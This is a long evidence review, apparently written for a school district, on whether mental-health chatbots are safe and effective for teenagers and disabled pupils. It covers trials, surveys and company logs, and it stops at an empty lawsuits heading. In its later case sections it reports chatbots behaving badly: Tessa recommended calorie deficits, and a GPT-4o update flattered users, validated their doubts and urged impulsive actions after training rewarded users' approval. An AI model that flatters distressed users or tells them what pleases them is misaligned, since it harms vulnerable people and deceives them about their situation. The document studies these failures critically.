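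These trials were too short to detect harms that develop slowly. Limbic's trial lasted six weeks and Therabot's eight, but a pupil who gets the district's chatbot at 13 could still be using it at 17. A user might gradually stop confiding in friends, put off seeing a doctor because the chatbot seems enough, or come to depend on it. The benefits may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2024 analysis by Zhong and colleagues that detected no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, most of all in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and nobody knows whether it would have kept rising.

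## Studies with children and disabled people

Trials with adults are only indirect evidence about the district's teenage pupils, some of whom are disabled. Seven searches of PubMed, preprints and news reports up to December 2026 found no completed controlled trial of a language model tool for distress in which every participant was under 18. A systematic search might find one, but there can't be many.

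### Trials and pilots with under-18s

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *StageWell*, tried out a chatbot with secondary pupils upset about everyday problems. Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*, planned a trial for teenagers waiting to see a psychiatrist. Their chatbot, emol, used preprogrammed sessions and may not have run on a language model. Two other tools offer less direct support. *Lilo* (2026) lets children practise handling unpleasant WhatsApp chats with AI characters, and *PACEE* (2025) helps parents talk to young children about emotions.

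| Study | Who took part | Comparison | Permission | Protection if something went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 28 Chinese secondary pupils | None, only scores before and after one session | An ethics committee approved the pilot | No clinical cases, and the system is not meant for crises |
| Fujita and colleagues | Ages 12 to 18, with symptoms of depression | A website with general mental health information | Written consent from the teenager and a guardian | No urgent cases, and weekly checks by research assistants |
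| *Lilo* | Ages 9 to 11 | Children's own answers before the session | Parents' consent | One child at a time, on a supervised video call |
| *PACEE* | 16 parent–child pairs | An ordinary chatbot, which the same pairs also used | Consent from parents and children | The parent took part |

In the Chinese pilot, pupils' average rating of how they felt rose from 3.24 to 3.48 after one conversation, and 71 per cent found the chatbot helpful. Wang and colleagues present the pilot as a test of feasibility, not of whether the chatbot caused the improvement. Pupils may feel better after any quiet half hour, or give higher ratings to please the researchers. In a separate test of the same system, an AI judge found a critical fault, such as a safety risk or an invented fact, in 4 of 120 dialogues. At that rate, 28 sessions would have about a 39 per cent chance of showing no such fault.

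The Japanese trial produced no usable data. One of its four hospitals had an eight-month wait and more than 120 teenagers on its list. Of 96 eligible patients across the hospitals, 8 expressed interest and 3 consented, and all three then withdrew or were excluded. Participants were asked to complete weekly online assessments and fill in a diary with a pressure-sensing pen within two hours of waking, among other tasks. Fujita and colleagues suspect that the procedures, worries about privacy and a feeling that digital tools were irrelevant all put people off. The case for accepting weaker evidence is strongest for teenagers on long waiting lists, but this trial suggests that many of them may not want a chatbot, or at least not one that involves so much work.

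Fujita and colleagues recommend trying schools, where teenagers may find it easier to take part. That would help the district recruit, though pupils may also find it harder to refuse there.

A trial with children needs a plan for what happens when a child discloses danger. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies with under-18s, published from 2022 to August 2025. In some of them, children told chatbots about family conflicts and suicidal thoughts. Arrangements for responding vary. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of mostly small pilots, describes one study that told participants no counsellor would monitor them and another that said a psychologist would, but not in real time. A psychologist who checks messages once a day could learn of a child's overdose hours too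 late to help.

According to *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a 2026 review, the evidence is strongest for software that flags possible risk for a person to check, and much weaker for chatbots that handle a crisis on their own, especially with adolescents. But Schleider and Morris (2026) point out in *Debate* that a chatbot can also fail a teenager if it only refuses and gives a helpline number. They want general-purpose chatbots to connect users with support that researchers have already tested. Morris co-founded Koko, so he has some stake in the outcome, but a trial could easily test the proposal by counting how many distressed pupils reached a counsellor.

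Much of the other research on chatbots for young people was done without young participants. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) relied on artificial users and clinical experts. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao, 2025), trained raters played the young people. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark presented ten bots with three fictional teenagers.

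Buyers also need to check what ages a study covers when it mentions adolescents. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* is a meta-analysis of trials with "adolescents and young adults", defined as people aged 15 to 39. A chatbot maker could quote it accurately to a school, even though most people in that age range left school years ago.

### Why adults are a poor guide

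Children's understanding of chatbots changes as they grow up. In 20 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, treating it as a teacher, a playmate, a close friend or even a parent. Romantic attachment appeared only among children at the stage of abstract reasoning, which begins at about 12. All the district's pupils have reached that age, so they may understand the software better than a seven-year-old does, but they could also become romantically attached to it.

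Children may also feel responsible for the machine. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) describes a pilot in which a robot talked with two neurodivergent children and their parents during a game. When the robot expressed frustration, both children petted it, unprompted, to comfort it. Two children are far too few to show how common this is, but a child who thinks a chatbot has feelings might hesitate to report it or stop using it.

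Dependence could also matter more for teenagers than for most adults, because teenagers are still learning to confide in friends. The studies with children were mostly too short to show how much difference this makes, as most lasted only one session or a few.

Participants in the Therabot trial decided for themselves to join, but a pupil may need a parent's signature, and the parent may later read her conversations or take away her phone. A trial that requires parental permission will tend to miss pupils whose parents disapprove of therapy or are the source of the problem. Those pupils might include some who would benefit most from a private outlet and some who are most at risk from a bad reply.

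### When adult data can stand in for child data

Medicine has a formal method, called paediatric extrapolation, for deciding how much adult evidence can be used for children. Drug regulators adopted a guideline on it, *Pediatric Extrapolation E11A* (2024), through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets shared technical standards for medicines. The FDA has had guidance on a similar approach for medical devices since 2016.

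Under the European Medicines Agency's edition of *ICH guideline E11A pediatric extrapolation*, the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment must be sufficiently similar in adults and children. Pharmacology includes how much of the drug gets into the body and what it does there. The greater the similarity between adults and children, the less new evidence developers have to collect from children.

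Results from antibiotic trials in adults are relatively easy to apply to children. The same bacterium may infect both, and doctors can measure the drug in a child's blood and adjust the dose until the level matches the one that worked in adults. Researchers then mainly need to confirm the dose and check its safety.

Antidepressants show how the method can go wrong, because their risks differ with age. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of these drugs in children and adolescents. About 4 per cent of those taking a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those taking a placebo, though no one in the trials died by suicide. Later analysis found no such increase in adults over 24.

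For the district's chatbot, the three assumptions look like this:

| What must be similar | The antibiotic | The district's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | The same infection | Adults in the trials often had clinical symptoms, but most pupils don't |
| Pharmacology | Doctors can match the level in the blood | Nobody knows what to match, and each user gets different text |
| Response to treatment | The drug kills the same bacterium | Unknown, and pupils may trust or depend on the chatbot in different ways |

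The assumption that the disease is similar fails first. The evidence that adults benefit comes mainly from people with symptoms, so it doesn't apply to most pupils, who have no symptoms, even before considering their age.

A 16-year-old with depression is a closer match to adults, so for her the problem is measuring the dose. Time spent with the chatbot is a poor measure, as the Limbic trial showed. She may get quite different advice from an adult who used the chatbot for just as long.

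Adult results can still reduce the testing needed with children. RAPS's *ICH drafts guideline on pediatric extrapolation* reports that the draft guideline applied the same principle to safety data. If a chatbot encourages adults to stop their medication, the district can reject it without a trial with teenagers. A good safety record with adults is less useful, because it can't rule out harms specific to teenagers.

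The guideline also addresses the delay of years between adult and child trials. Allucent's *ICH E11A*, a consultancy's summary, says the guideline strongly suggests including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the three similarities hold. A chatbot trial for depression could enrol people aged 16 and over and report the youngest group separately, but it would be little help in deciding whether to give the chatbot to a healthy 13-year-old.

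### Noora and autistic users

Noora is a chatbot from Stanford University that coaches autistic people in replying to other people's good and bad news. For *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 to either Noora or a waitlist, with 15 in each group. Two adolescents who did not give assent did not take part.

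Noora begins each exercise with a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user says whether it is positive, neutral or negative, and then replies. GPT-4 grades the reply and explains the grade. Confetti appears on the screen after a good reply, and a sample answer written by the researchers appears after a poor one. The researchers asked users to do ten of these exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

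Before and after those weeks, a specialist chatted with each participant by video for about 20 minutes and worked in at least five openings for an empathetic reply, such as mentioning a bad headache. The Noora group responded well to 17 per cent of these openings beforehand and 51 per cent afterwards, while the waitlist group went from 29 to 31 per cent. With five openings, the Noora group's gain is fewer than two extra good replies per conversation. The video chats are a stronger test than a score inside the app, because participants had to use the skill with a person. The specialist also didn't know which group 28 of the 30 participants were in.

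The random assignment was less sound. Because of a fault in Noora, the researchers removed the first ten people assigned to it and added ten replacements. The replacements seem to have gone straight into the Noora group, in which case two thirds of that group were not randomly assigned. The waitlist group also started 12 points higher, so it had a little less room to improve. The paper gives the Noora group's average gain as 37.67 points, but its before and after averages differ by 34.27. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) repeated the higher figure. The gap between the groups is still large enough to be encouraging, but a more rigorous trial is needed to confirm it.

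Noora also graded some answers incorrectly. Two human raters checked 300 of its grades and agreed with 85 per cent. In one exercise, a user answered a complaint about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too". Noora marked this wrong, but the raters thought it was fine. At that rate, about 30 of a user's 200 exercises would get the wrong grade, and someone who finds these conversations confusing may not be able to tell which grades are wrong.

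The researchers kept users safe largely by limiting what Noora could do. They worried that autistic adults might trust a chatbot too much and become more isolated, so they did not allow open-ended conversations. They also checked all of its roughly 330 opening statements in advance. The raters read 300 pieces of feedback and found none of them toxic. The district's chatbot has to respond to whatever an upset pupil types, so Noora's record offers little reassurance that it would be safe.

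Twenty autistic people tried Noora before the trial, and the researchers made changes in response, including the confetti. But the researchers decided what counted as a good reply and wrote the sample answers. Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, an anonymous blog post written from an autistic perspective, objects that nobody measured whether conversations felt better to the participants or left them less lonely. It also raises the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the difficulty doesn't lie only with the autistic person. The post accepts that the paper discusses this idea, but says it didn't influence what the researchers measured.

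That is mostly a fair criticism. The researchers did ask participants how confident they felt. The number who felt very confident responding to other people's good or bad news rose from two to four in the Noora group and stayed at one in the waitlist group. They also enrolled only people who were interested in taking part. But people can want help with conversation without agreeing that "Me too" is a bad answer. A follow-up trial could let each participant choose a goal at the start and ask their conversation partners whether they felt understood.

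Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, describes a second study with three interns aged 19 to 22 at a hospital. Each started using the chatbot, Noora, at a different time, and job coaches tested their replies in casual conversation throughout. If each person improves only after he starts, an outside event is unlikely to be the cause. All three improved, but the third improved markedly only once he could dictate his replies instead of typing them. If the study had allowed only typing, researchers could have concluded that Noora didn't work for him.

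### Other disabilities

*AΙ-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* reviews randomised trials of AI tools for people with ADHD, autism, mild intellectual disability and mild cognitive impairment. In one trial, a chatbot that read stories with children who had ADHD improved their emotional control as much as social workers did. This result is convincing only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference between the two. The amount of adult help also matters. *Does artificial intelligence-supported rhythm-enhanced phonological awareness training improve early reading in children* describes a trial with children who had ADHD, in which 30 trained assistants worked the equipment and drew the children's attention back to the chatbot, help that a pupil at home would not have.

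Noora's results provide little evidence about pupils with an intellectual disability. The researchers excluded five people who could not hold a conversation, and the only participant with a recorded intellectual disability was on the waitlist. Before running a trial, a district could do a simpler check by asking these pupils to explain in their own words what the chatbot has just advised. If they can't, there is little reason yet to measure its effect on their anxiety scores.

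A language model may help people who communicate through devices write their side of a conversation. Jayathilake and Ma's review includes a home trial of AI vocabulary suggestions for minimally verbal children. Many device users would want to communicate faster, but the suggestions may also lead to messages they didn't intend. Something similar happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand while she types. In controlled tests in the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers tended to name what the helper had seen. Researchers could test an AI device similarly by asking a pupil about something that only she knows.

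People with mild cognitive impairment can generally manage daily life, so results from trials with them may not apply to someone with dementia who forgets what a chatbot told her an hour ago. She might also forget an upsetting conversation before a researcher's weekly call, so somebody would have to observe her while she uses the product. Her family may value a chatbot that keeps her occupied, and researchers who asked only the family could miss that she dislikes it.

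Adult trials often exclude people with severe mental illness, but these people still use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people with various conditions who were seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a general-purpose chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 had found it unhelpful. A survey can't establish whether the chatbot made anything worse, but these results are a good reason to include such patients in supervised trials.

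### Separate proof for every group

If a district demanded a full trial for every group of pupils, some groups would never get a chatbot. Suppose 40 of its 50,000 pupils type with a head pointer. If all 40 joined a trial, with 20 in each arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.62 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The trial could fail to detect a benefit twice the average in adults. Few makers would pay for such a trial when they could more cheaply declare the chatbot unsuitable for these pupils.

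If the district asks for no separate evidence, it would in effect be testing the chatbot on the 40 pupils. Nobody would have described the risk to them, and no researcher would be there to notice if it went badly.

Disability advocates have argued for both access and caution. In 1972 the American writer Robert Perske defended the "dignity of risk", arguing that people who shield disabled adults and children from every ordinary danger also deny them a normal life. On that view, a pupil shouldn't have to wait years for a tool her classmates already use. Other advocates invoke the slogan "nothing about us without us". Autism Answers Back warns that schools and employers may buy training that teaches autistic people to imitate everyone else, based on scores from measures that autistic people did not choose. Both sides can cite the United Nations convention on disability rights, which commits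 governments to promoting affordable new technology for disabled people and to consulting them closely, including disabled children, on decisions that affect them.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the district separates what disabled pupils probably share with their classmates from what they probably don't. A pupil who uses a head pointer may get anxious before exams for much the same reasons as her classmates, so a good trial with them is some evidence that the coping skills would help her. The trial wouldn't show whether the chatbot will wait long enough for her to finish a sentence or understand her abbreviations. She and a few other pupils could help to answer those questions in an afternoon.

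To find out whether the chatbot helps, the district could copy the internship study, giving the chatbot to six such pupils at staggered times and measuring something they have chosen, such as how quickly they can get help when upset. A study of six pupils could show whether the tool is useful to people like them. To learn about rare harms, the district would have to rely on evidence from other pupils and keep checking on these six after release.

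## What records of use and surveys show

Few teenagers have taken part in trials of support chatbots, but millions have asked a chatbot for help with their feelings. Surveys, company logs and health records can show how common this is and reveal early signs of harm. They seldom show whether a chatbot caused the harm, because people chose for themselves whether to use one.

### How many young people ask

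In November 2026 GAO reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching figure. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by much of the same team, found a lower figure, as did Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).

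| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, February to March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 | Whether they had sought advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Pew Research Center, September to October 2025 | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Whether they had ever used a chatbot to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
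| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 | Whether they had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, meaning when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a press release from the organisation that ran both of the larger age-range surveys, described a rise of more than 40 per cent in a year, but the surveys were about nine months apart. The second also added the word "stressed", which applies to most teenagers at some point. The rise is probably too big to be chance, but it may come mostly from people who ask only occasionally. The share of users who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5 to 42.8 per cent, so monthly users hardly changed as a share of all young people, at 8.6 per cent in the first survey and 8.2 per cent in the second.

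Both surveys found higher use among people aged 18 to 21. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the rate was roughly 8 per cent in the first survey and 16 per cent in the second. At the second rate, about 8,000 of the district's 50,000 pupils would already have asked a chatbot for this kind of help. At Pew's rate, the number would be 6,000. A pupil who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might say yes to McBain's question and no to Pew's, because she doesn't think of that as emotional support.

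Newer figures are higher but harder to interpret. In *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. Because the figure combines the two uses, it can't show how many teenagers want emotional support. Chatterjee's second NPR story, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), cites data from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, showing that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. Many of the district's future pupils will therefore arrive with habits already formed.

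In the November 2025 survey, two thirds of users called the advice somewhat helpful, a quarter very helpful and 8.3 per cent not helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that chatbots tend to flatter people, which may raise the ratings without improving the advice. The ratings also cover everything from a bad mood to a crisis. That may be why they are so much higher than those from the German psychotherapy clinic, where most patients who had used a chatbot during a crisis found it unhelpful.

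### What OpenAI counted in its logs

A company that runs a chatbot can analyse what people write instead of asking them to remember it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had recently announced about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people.

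To make such an estimate, a company writes a guide to what counts as a sign. OpenAI had clinicians review its guides. Software then searches conversations for those signs, and the company counts the users the software flags. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved and might not be comparable with later ones. Researchers were still citing the October 2025 estimates in August 2026.

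Rare events are hard to count because even a good detector can flag more people wrongly than correctly. Suppose 75 of the district's 50,000 pupils (0.15 per cent) are at risk in a given week. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them will flag about 68. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 49,925, that adds about 499 pupils, so only 12 per cent of the 567 flagged pupils are at risk.

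In general, if π is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged users who are truly at risk is

*s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

A flag from this detector is still worth following up, because a flagged pupil is eighty times as likely to be at risk as a pupil picked at random. The share of flagged pupils who are at risk also depends heavily on π. If 1 per cent of all pupils were at risk, nearly half of those flagged would be. The rate among pupils could well be higher than among ChatGPT's users in general, since one in five US high school students said in a 2023 government survey that they had considered attempting suicide.

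The same errors affect the estimate of π. The detector flags 1.13 per cent of pupils, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this with π = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), where *r* is the share flagged. But if *f* were 0.9 per cent, the same number of flags would give an estimate of 0.26 per cent, and if it were 1.1 per cent, only 0.04 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its figures, but its post doesn't give its detector's error rates.

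Definitions can make an even bigger difference. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, had a language model classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. In 0.21 per cent, a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, while 4.90 per cent touched on mental health in any way. A company could truthfully publish the lower figure to make the problem look small, or the higher one to make the market look large.

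The higher figure is also less reliable. When human reviewers checked 370 conversations, they found that the classifier had wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of those unrelated to mental health. At that rate, it would have flagged around 31,000 conversations in the full collection even if none had been about mental health, which is about as many as the 30,394 counted under the broad definition. Users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may have left out their most private problems.

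Logs can also show how a chatbot responds, but not what a user did after closing the app. OpenAI estimated that a model update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. OpenAI's post gives no starting rate for ordinary use, so the fall could have been from 10 per cent of replies to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. OpenAI also defined what counted as undesirable, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

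### Searching health records for harm

Health records can show what happens to people outside their chatbot conversations, but only what clinicians write down. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and judged that 38 patients might have been harmed by using chatbots, most often through worsening delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

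In Aarhus University's *New research*, lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that the records miss many. Only about 0.2 per cent of patients had a chatbot mentioned in their notes, while one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Danish clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots, and patients may not mention them unprompted. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that, of 42 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for their mental health and had also been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. But the records probably miss helpful and harmless use too, so the 38 cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

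A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee covered patients with psychosis from December 2022 to April 2026. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* sorts 73 patients into three groups. Raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that develop or worsen alongside chatbot use, and that 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it, so a delusion about a chatbot is not enough to show that using one caused harm.

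Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups. Chatbots may be most dangerous early in the illness, but the difference could also reflect age, since people in a first episode are usually young and young people use chatbots more. Doctors may also ask more about possible triggers when a patient has never been psychotic before. Most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably flattering model, in May 2024, but chatbot use and press coverage were growing over the same period.

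In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said he had expected a wave of such patients at his hospital in Boston, but it never came. His experience is compatible with the Danish study. If the true rate were 38 cases in 54,000 patients, a psychiatrist with 500 patients would probably see none over nearly three years. These reports make it unlikely that chatbots are causing large numbers of psychiatric admissions, but they can't rule out serious harm to a small proportion of a very large number of users.

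They also can't establish what caused the harm that doctors did see. UCSF (2026), reporting on research at the University of California, San Francisco, describes three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, just as taking a lot of showers can be a symptom of emerging mania. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may make the illness start sooner or become more severe in someone already susceptible. All three would look much the same to a doctor who first meets the patient in the emergency department. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

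### Who uses chatbots and who stops answering

Distressed people are more likely to turn to a chatbot. In the November 2025 survey, 27.7 per cent of young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2 per cent overall. This can make a harmless product look dangerous. For example, a school might have 1,000 pupils, 200 of them depressed, and a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. If 80 of the depressed pupils and 120 of the others use it, 40 per cent of users will be depressed, compared with 15 per cent of non-users.

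Adjusting for how depressed pupils were at the start would only partly correct for this, as with loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI experiment. The bias can also favour the chatbot if the pupils who try it are those most determined to get better.

A second bias comes from people who do not answer. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 of its 1,000 users worse. If 60 per cent of the unharmed users complete a survey but only 20 per cent of the harmed ones do, 20 of the 560 respondents will have been harmed. The measured rate of harm will be 3.6 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Surveys also miss pupils who have died, and pupils in hospital are unlikely to respond. McBain and colleagues got responses from 58.4 per cent of the young people they contacted, a respectable rate for this kind of survey, but nobody knows how the rest would have answered.

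Company logs have the same gap. A user who writes every night for a month and then stops may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or come to serious harm, and her record looks the same in each case.

### Data that could show cause

Surveys and records show that a very large number of people in distress use chatbots, and they give doctors reason to ask patients with psychosis about their chatbot use. Finding out whether chatbots cause the distress or psychosis would require combining data that companies, hospitals and schools mostly hold separately.

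The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish their definitions and their detectors' error rates along with their estimates. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, requests for clinical help and broader emotional conversations separately. If all companies did this, readers could compare them, and a regulator could see whether a new model had made things worse.

Researchers at UCSF and Stanford planned to begin a study in 2026 comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment. The dates of the messages could show whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after heavy chatbot use began. If the delusions came first, the chatbot can't have started them, though it may have made them worse. Even if the heavy use came first, something else, such as lack of sleep, could have caused both. The researchers would also need logs from similar patients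 who stayed well, to check whether a worrying pattern is more common among those who developed delusions.

Companies could provide stronger evidence when they update their models. If a company gives a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users first, any later difference in hospital admissions between the halves is probably due to the update. This could show whether a less flattering model is safer, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Because serious outcomes are rare, the comparison would need a very large number of users who had agreed to let researchers link their records.

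Getting that agreement may be the hardest part. In the November 2025 survey, 63.3 per cent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A pupil who learns that researchers may read her conversations could become less honest in them or stop writing altogether. Letting approved researchers analyse the records on a secure system, without taking copies or seeing names, would reduce the risk. The district could start less intrusively by having its counsellors ask every pupil they see whether she uses a chatbot and record the answers in the same way.

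## Case reports, withdrawals and lawsuits

Accounts of individual failures can show why a particular chatbot went wrong, which surveys and logs seldom do. One of the best-documented failures is that of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. It did well in a randomised trial but later gave dieting advice to the public.

### Tessa

Researchers at Washington University in St Louis, Stanford and other universities based Tessa on an online prevention course. The course worked better when a person guided users through it, but providing guides for large numbers of women was too expensive, so the team tried a chatbot with replies written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said AI "isn't ready for this population", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

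The script also had faults. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team read Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users over six months. One user, asked when she had felt best about her body, said it was when she was underweight, and Tessa congratulated her. The team replaced many of the cheerful stock replies with neutral ones. From March 2020 they found only a few minor errors in some 26,000 user comments. Once a scripted reply is corrected, it stays corrected. Reading the conversations took at most 60 hours, but at the same rate, reading those of 50,000 pupils would take about 1,250 hours.

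*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist and followed them for six months. Their average age was 21, according to MDedge. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more with Tessa (effect size 0.19 at six months). Overall eating disorder symptoms improved more with Tessa at three months but not at six, and depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

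Most encouragingly, the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with Tessa as in the waitlist group (95 per cent interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 80 per cent of the waitlist group had stayed free of one, that ratio would mean just under 90 per cent with Tessa. Comparing Tessa with a waitlist may have exaggerated its benefit, but few support tools have evidence this good.

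In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later that year Cass, the company that ran the software, added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Cass said its contract allowed the change, but NEDA said nobody had told it and it would not have agreed.

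In May 2023 news broke that NEDA was closing its helpline, which had taken calls from nearly 70,000 people the year before. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people like her. It soon recommended a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie deficit. Fortune (2023) reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

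NEDA had good evidence, but for a different product. The trial tested sentences that researchers had written and could correct, so it couldn't show whether the sentences the new feature composed were safe. The chatbot's name and purpose stayed the same, and NEDA still believed it was offering the original. The users may also have been different, since the trial excluded women who already had an eating disorder, while anyone could open NEDA's website.

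A change control plan of the kind the FDA accepts would have required Cass to say in advance how it would test such a feature.

The screenshots don't show how often Tessa gave bad advice in ordinary use. Cass said the news had drawn many people to the site to test Tessa with questions about weight loss. The generative feature also may not have been the only problem. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity had complained that Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said that wording came from the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. The text soon disappeared, but the complaint was also a reason to check for other changes.

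### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

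OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of the checks that failed. Offline tests, in which staff run the model on prepared material, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

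The small release failed as a safeguard because OpenAI compared the models on users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use. A more agreeable model would tend to do well on those measures whether or not it was better for users. During training, OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably pushed the model towards agreeing, because people sometimes rate agreement highly.

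Including more users would have made OpenAI surer that people liked the update, but it would not have shown whether the update was good for them. If 60 per cent of 100 users prefer a new version, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points either side. With 10,000 users, it extends about 1 point.

User ratings still have some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Problems that nobody has thought of are also hard to test for. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was already researching emotional reliance, and neither was part of its decision to release.

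A school district could make the same mistake by relying on a satisfaction survey. If a pupil writes that everyone in her class hates her, a chatbot that agrees may get a better rating than one that asks what happened. The district could send a few hundred messages like hers to the old and new versions of the chatbot and ask counsellors to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them.

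OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user data look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. That may help, but the volunteers will probably like ChatGPT more than most users do and be less likely to be in distress.

### The lawsuits

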